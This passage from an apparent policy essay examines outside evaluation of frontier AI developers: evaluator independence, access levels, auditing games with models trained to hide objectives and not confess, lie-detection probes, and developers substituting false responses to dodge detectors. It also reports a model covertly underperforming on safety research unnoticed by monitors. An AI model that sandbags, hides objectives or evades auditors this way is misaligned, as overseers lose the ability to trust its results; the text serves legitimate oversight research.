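The evidence on independence is more mixed. METR publicly found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support one of its conclusions, a criticism that a captured evaluator would be unlikely to publish. METR also accepts no payment for its assessments, so it lacks the financial motive that distorted the audits in Gujarat. But it depends on the companies for access. Of the 15 reports METR lists on the abilities of particular models, 12 covered models from OpenAI or Anthropic, and METR worked with the developer on all 12. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen,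 two Chinese developers that let anyone download their models. Readers also cannot tell how many criticisms METR softened or left out.

The closest thing to a reply from METR is *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), though Ajeya Cotra, one of the Hugging Face investigators, wrote it in her own name and was not responding directly to Gyges. Cotra argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Outside scientists would still have to trust an evaluator not to lie, but they could judge its reasoning for themselves. They could then tell which evaluators were competent, and companies would find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones.

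Cotra also thinks much of the talk about "verifying" safety claims is premature, because the claims are too vague to prove or disprove. In her view, evaluators should first produce more concrete evidence about the risks and how companies manage them. She regards the Hugging Face report as close to this ideal and says a careful reader can interpret it about as well as she can.

For the Hugging Face report, publishing evidence is a reasonable answer to doubts about METR's judgment, because readers can examine dozens of quoted passages and a long account of the methods. It is a much weaker answer for the assessment of Anthropic's research that METR published six weeks after her essay, since most of the best evidence is missing. Publishing evidence also doesn't give an evaluator the authority that Gyges wants it to have. If a company can dismiss an evaluator, an agency can't count on it being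 there the following year, even if it is honest and rigorous.

### Designing an embedded assessment

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* sets out seven decisions that companies and evaluators have to make, and recommends an answer to each.

| Decision | Main options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Monitoring of internal agents; their permissions and security controls; whether models are aligned | At least all three |
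| Information | Systems, staff and documents | The same access as employees who do similar work, with reasons for any refusal |
| Duration | Fixed, flexible or continuous | Continuous |
| Timing | When the developer chooses, at regular intervals, after an event, or unannounced | Continuous work, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| Terms | Access rights, security rules, independence and legal protection | Agree on all of them in advance |
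| Publication | Nothing, a statement that the assessment happened, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every three months |
| Escalation | No procedure, a senior employee, the board or another oversight body, or a government | A named senior employee first, then the board for serious or unresolved problems |

The Hugging Face investigation shows why it helps to agree on terms in advance. The investigators negotiated their scope while OpenAI was still dealing with the attack, and they needed a new invitation for each return visit. A team already at OpenAI would have known which records existed and might have started on the day the company discovered its own role. OpenAI would also have found it harder to exclude its safeguards from the investigation if an existing agreement had covered them.

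If companies had to give reasons for refusing information, evaluators could more easily detect when they were choosing which requests to answer. One refusal on security grounds may mean little, but if a company refused ten requests about the same internal model, the evaluator could report the pattern even without knowing what the records contained. The paper would also let companies redact only narrowly defined sensitive information, so they could not remove a finding just because it was unfavorable. Evaluators would say whether a redaction mattered to their conclusions.

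Companies have legitimate concerns about letting outsiders in. Evaluators may come across trade secrets by accident, and answering their questions takes time that engineers could spend fixing problems. The paper suggests supervising evaluators' activity, limiting what they can take off the premises and restricting when they can join a competitor. But close supervision would show a company what its evaluators suspect. The European Commission can avoid this problem in its own evaluations by requiring the developer to switch off logging.

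Continuous access is probably the most valuable of these recommendations, but it increases the risk of capture, as it does with bank examiners. A second organization could repeat some of the work as a check. Only a few organizations now have the necessary skills, so a company that falls out with one may have trouble finding a credible replacement. That gives evaluators more bargaining power than Gyges acknowledges, especially with companies that have publicly promised to host them.

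### What reaches a regulator

The 2026 engagements were private agreements, so governments learned from them mainly what METR published. METR is working with AISI and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office, but this doesn't by itself entitle officials to see what a company has shown METR in confidence.

A British parliamentary committee looked into METR's findings on the pace of research at Anthropic. On 27 November its chair, Liam Byrne, asked the company about the basis for the redactions in METR's report. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the information was commercially sensitive and that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report, so the committee had only the public version. White broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made it "hard for others to verify METR's work".

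Escalation could give officials more information, but under the design in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* they would usually be told last. An evaluator would first take a serious problem to a senior employee, then to a body such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The paper proposes involving a government only as the practice matures, and only for particularly serious or unresolved problems that the company's own governance had failed to address. This gives the company a chance to fix the problem quickly, but also lets it argue for months about whether the problem is serious enough to report.

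A law could shorten that route by requiring evaluators to send the regulator a copy of every private report. Gujarat's auditors sent theirs to both the plant and the Pollution Control Board. While access remains voluntary, this rule might lead companies to stop inviting evaluators, as METR feared they would after the Hugging Face investigation. A law that also made access compulsory would prevent that. A narrower rule might require evaluators to report only certain findings, such as a serious weakness that the company had not fixed within 30 days.

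The European Commission may be able to obtain redacted evidence without a new law, because it can already issue information orders under the AI Act. Officials could use METR's table of evidence it could not discuss to decide what to request. An outside evaluator can therefore point an agency to the right documents without breaking a confidence. The table would not help with subjects that evaluators had agreed not to examine, such as OpenAI's plans to prevent another attack, so officials would have to come up with those questions themselves.

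## Tests of how much access an evaluator needs

Even a company that allows outside evaluation decides how much of the model evaluators can examine. METR's work at Anthropic and OpenAI can't show what its staff would have found with more or less access, because nobody repeated the same assessment with a different level of access. Researchers can test how much access matters by training a fault into a model, hiding it from auditors and varying what the auditors can see.

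### From replies to training data

A language model turns a question into long lists of numbers and passes them through dozens of layers of calculation to produce a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) it might write next. An evaluator with the least access sees only the model's replies, sometimes along with its written reasoning. An evaluator who also sees the token probabilities can tell how close the model came to writing something else. For example, a model might refuse to explain an attack but give a 30% probability to a token that would have begun a helpful answer. The evaluator could tell from one attempt that the refusal is fragile, instead of repeating the question dozens of times.

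Activations, the numbers a model computes in its layers, may contain information that never appears in its reply. An evaluator who can also work with the weights can train the model further, for example to test whether an ability is missing or only suppressed. Training data can help show where a behavior came from and whether the model was trained on the test questions.

In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) use "grey-box" to mean limited access to a model's probabilities or activations, a level between black-box and white-box access. They consider information and time separately, because an evaluator with deep access can still run out of time. AISI and the evaluator Apollo Research, for example, had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

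Europe's code of practice promises evaluators "appropriate" access, which can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or something "more innovative", but it doesn't specify what access these standards require. Charnock and colleagues suggest that they correspond to three packages, ranging from black-box access with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information. A developer could argue for a narrower interpretation.

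The term "grey-box" has more than one meaning. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for access to the records of a model in use, such as its instructions, logs and actions, but not to its weights or training data. An evaluator given "grey-box access" under one definition could therefore lack everything the other includes. The European Commission avoided this problem in its July 2026 regulation by listing what access can cover. The forensics paper's standard example of a black-box investigator is an outside regulator who arrives after an incident, and its example of a white-box investigator is the model's owner.

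Deeper access carries risks for the developer. Word probabilities can help an outsider work out a model's size and design, and evaluators who can retrain a model could make it more dangerous. Charnock and colleagues think developers can reduce these risks with interfaces that let evaluators run some white-box tests without holding the weights.

### Searching for a hidden objective

In a 2025 experiment, researchers trained a language model to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded it, and to hide that objective. Four teams then searched for the objective without knowing what it was. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams found it. Goyal and colleagues report that a team with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only send queries did not.

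That result favors deeper access, but only one team lacked it. That team had neither the weights nor the training data, so its failure doesn't show which of them mattered, and it may also have been less skilled or less lucky. In another 2025 game, black-box access was not enough for auditors to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

Human teams can't play such a game again once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. They trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favoring Russia's interests. They also trained the models not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses per investigation and succeeded if any was right.

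The agent succeeded in 35.5% of investigations when it used ordinary conversation, and in 58.0% with its best tool, which used a second AI model to write many varied prompts. Tools that examined activations did less well. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one of the easier groups of models, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on models with the strongest training against confession. One tool was meant to make the model more honest, but models often admitted to faults they did not have, so the agent pursued false leads.

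White-box access may still be useful despite these results, because the agent often failed to use what its tools found, and a better investigator might succeed. Some of the successful black-box tools also needed more than a customer's account, because they let the agent choose the opening words of the model's reply. A developer could withhold that control and still claim to provide black-box access.

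The success rates also overstate the agent's usefulness. An agency that received ten suspicions from it would have at least nine false leads to check. The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models, averaging 51.3% across tools for the easiest group and 22.2% for the hardest. Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which group future frontier models will most resemble. They also warn that deliberately implanted behaviors may be easier to find than ones that develop gradually in ordinary training.

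### Trading access for queries and computing power

The debate about access usually leaves out how many questions an auditor can ask and how much computing power it has to analyze the answers. In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues varied these two resources along with access. Their auditor was a probe, a small neural network that learned from cases with known answers and then judged new ones. They measured its computing power by its number of parameters, the values it adjusts as it learns, and ran each combination 64 times.

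| | Estimating unfairness | Catching false responses | Catching lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question for the auditor | How differently does the model treat two groups? | Does this response belong to the query the auditor sent? | Is the model's reply a lie? |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Number of queries | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | Up to 1,400 for each model | Between 100 and 3,000 replies from each model |
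| Size of the probe | 500 to 200,000 parameters | 500 to 100,000 parameters | About 1,200 to 30,000 parameters |
| Measure of success | Average error | AUROC | AUROC |
| What helped most | Queries and computing power | Access | Access to one layer |

The classifiers were simple programs that sorted cases into two classes, much as a lender approves or rejects applicants. Each case consisted of only five numbers, one of which identified the group in the unfairness task. AUROC is the chance that the auditor finds a randomly chosen false response more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

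For unfairness, the auditor had to estimate the difference between the two groups' average results. With a reasonably large probe, more queries reduced the error by 4 to 10 percentage points, while more access reduced it by only 1 to 3. This makes sense because the auditor can calculate the difference from the results alone, given enough of them. A regulator could do this kind of audit without seeing inside the model.

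The results were different for detecting lies, in a test where the language models sometimes had instructions to deceive and the auditor saw the question and reply but not the instructions. Access to the layer nearest the output raised AUROC by an average of 0.13, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. Increasing the number of replies from 100 to 3,000 added about 0.17 without access to any layers, but only about 0.06 with access. A probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

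Goyal and colleagues argue that one resource can sometimes replace another. To test this, they plotted lines connecting the combinations of resources that gave equally good audits. For the language model Mistral, an auditor could make up for a missing layer of activations by using ten times as many replies. It scored 0.856 with 1,000 replies and their word probabilities, and 0.849 with 100 replies and one layer of activations. For Qwen, even 3,000 replies with word probabilities gave only 0.884, against 0.983 for 100 replies with the layer.

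An agency could use such results in negotiations. If a developer refused to share activations, the agency could ask for more queries instead, but only for tasks where extra queries can make up for the missing activations. The number of extra queries needed also differs between models, so a rule based on tests of Mistral could leave an auditor of Qwen with too little access.

The auditor did much worse on kinds of lie it had not trained on. With the most data and access, its average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For Llama and Mistral, it did no better than guessing when the lie was a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question from a user with harmful intentions. More data and access sometimes made the results worse, perhaps because the auditor had learned details specific to the original lies. An agency that tested its lie detector only on the kinds of lie it was trained on could therefore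 greatly overestimate how well it works.

### When the developer submits a false response

The false-response task comes closest to strategic disclosure because the developer, not the model, is dishonest. The auditor sends a query, and the developer returns the model's response to a different one. The response is genuine, so it doesn't look invented. A developer does something similar when it gives an agency accurate test results for an older model or for an easier version of the task.

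To make the substitution hard to spot, the researchers chose a query that closely resembled the original but produced the opposite answer with about the same confidence. When the auditor could see only the final answer, its AUROC stayed at about 0.50 regardless of the number of queries or the size of its probe. Seeing the model's numerical score instead of only its yes-or-no answer raised AUROC by an average of 0.08. Access to the layer nearest the output added another 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. The layer nearest the input probably helps because it retains details of the query that the model actually received.

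The auditor also needed less access when the developer was less careful. In a variation, the researchers substituted the most similar query with the opposite answer, ignoring the model's confidence. The model's confidence on these substitutes tended to be very low, so the numerical score alone was enough to catch nearly all of them.

With full access to the layers, the average AUROC was about 0.69. That average includes auditors with only one query per model to learn from, who did little better than guessing, so the other auditors averaged higher. But a rough calculation shows how a developer could evade a detector of that quality by falsifying only some responses. Suppose the auditor's suspicion scores follow bell curves, its errors on different responses are independent, and it accepts a 5% risk of accusing an honest developer. It would catch a single false response about 17% of the time.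 If it combined its scores for 100 responses, it would almost certainly notice if all of them were false, but would have only about a 17% chance of noticing if ten were.

The auditor also learned from labeled examples of honest and false responses from about 1,050 other models, which an agency would not have. The developer in the experiment handed over the real activations for the substituted query. A more determined developer might try to alter the activations too, though Goyal and colleagues think activations across many layers would be harder to fake than a single answer.

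An agency that could run the model itself wouldn't need a detector, because it would know which query produced each response, but it would still need to confirm that it had the right model. For a model already on sale, officials could send the same queries through an ordinary customer account and compare the results, allowing for differences in safeguards. They couldn't make this comparison for an internal model.

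### How much confidence an audit deserves

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels that indicate how far readers can rely on an audit's conclusions. The levels combine access to the model with documents, interviews and time.

| Level | Typical length and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access and some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious gaps in safeguards | Intentional concealment; undisclosed models | $300,000–$600,000 |
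| 2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, sample logs and staff interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of favorable test results | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years; white-box access and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring equipment; collusion | Several million dollars a year |
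| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, several audit teams and short-notice inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The paper recommends level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, it said that level 3 might become possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic probably come closest to level 2.

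At level 1, auditors largely take the company's word for what they can't see. At level 2, they can rerun some of the company's own tests, which would expose a developer that had reported only its best results. But they still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them and that the parts they examine are representative, so a developer that concealed an entire model could pass audits at both levels.

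The paper proposes safeguards against omissions for the highest levels. Auditors could choose logs at random, compare public documents with private ones and pay whistleblowers. They could also check whether the models they knew about accounted for all the computing power the company had used. If a company had run a cluster for 100 days and its known projects explained only 70, the auditors would ask about the other 30. If a company refused access without a good reason, they would assume the worst. Grossman's buyers also assume the worst about a silent seller, but auditors would know which request the company had refused.

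These levels are expert judgments, and nobody seems to have measured how much more a level 2 audit finds than a level 1 audit. The results of Goyal and colleagues suggest that a single scale may also be too simple. An auditor measuring unfairness might learn more from many queries at level 1 than from a few at level 3.

### Hiding the questions from the developer

Evaluators usually send their questions through the developer's own system, where the developer could read them and use them to train its next model or to work out what an agency suspects. Contracts can forbid this, but the evaluator can't easily check whether the developer complies. The evaluator could instead run the model on its own computers, but the developer would have to hand over the model's weights and risk their theft.

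*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes an August 2026 pilot in which Google DeepMind put a model and the evaluators' prompts into an enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner should be unable to read. This kept the model's weights hidden from the evaluators and the prompts hidden from Google.

The nonprofit OpenMined wrote the software that ran the test, and its *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* identifies the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI, the institute behind *Frontier AI Auditing*, used unreleased prompts from the benchmarking group MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own. Google could see neither the prompts nor the model's responses. Anthropic and AISI had tried the method in 2024, but with an old public model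 and public questions, so neither side had anything to protect.

An enclave could also prevent the kind of substitution that Goyal and colleagues studied. If software approved by both sides passes each prompt to the model and returns the response directly to the evaluator, the developer cannot swap responses. The pilot did not fully meet that standard. According to the partners' technical report, AVERI could not inspect all the code, and Google's own services helped verify that the enclave was genuine.

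The model was also small enough to run on a single chip, unlike the largest frontier models. The pilot is evidence that the method works but not that the model is safe, because the partners published no safety score. The evaluators still had only black-box access. An enclave can show which software ran, but not whether the developer has a more dangerous model somewhere else.

### When the developer does not know either

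Access rights can give an evaluator everything the developer has, but the developer may not understand its own model. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that GPT-6 Astra had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. The company's monitors mostly missed the behavior, and OpenAI did not find its exact cause.

If a model covertly underperforms on a test, its developer could give an agency every score and log and still understate what the model can do. No fine could deter this, because the developer would have withheld nothing. An outside evaluator who ran the same test would probably get the same misleading score, and that agreement could make the agency more confident in a wrong answer.

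In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. It also found that other methods can't yet fully replace reading that reasoning. A legal right to see a model's unedited reasoning may therefore become less useful over time, even if developers fully comply.

Outsiders can discover things a developer has missed, as METR did when it found weaknesses in two companies' monitoring. Deeper access helps when an evaluator has a method that can use it. But in the experiments, researchers knew what the fault was and could tell the auditor whether its answer was right. An evaluator who finds nothing wrong with an unfamiliar frontier system can't tell whether the system is sound or the tools are inadequate. The classifiers that Goyal and colleagues audited for false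 responses were far simpler than any frontier model, so the study's figures can't predict how often an agency would catch a real developer's false answers.

An agency could get a more relevant estimate by testing its evaluators on the frontier model itself. In a secure environment, one team could train a harmless hidden behavior into each of ten copies of the model, and another could search for the behaviors without knowing what they were. If the second team found six, the agency would know that its evaluators can miss a substantial share of faults even with full access to the model. Faults that nobody planted might be even harder to find.
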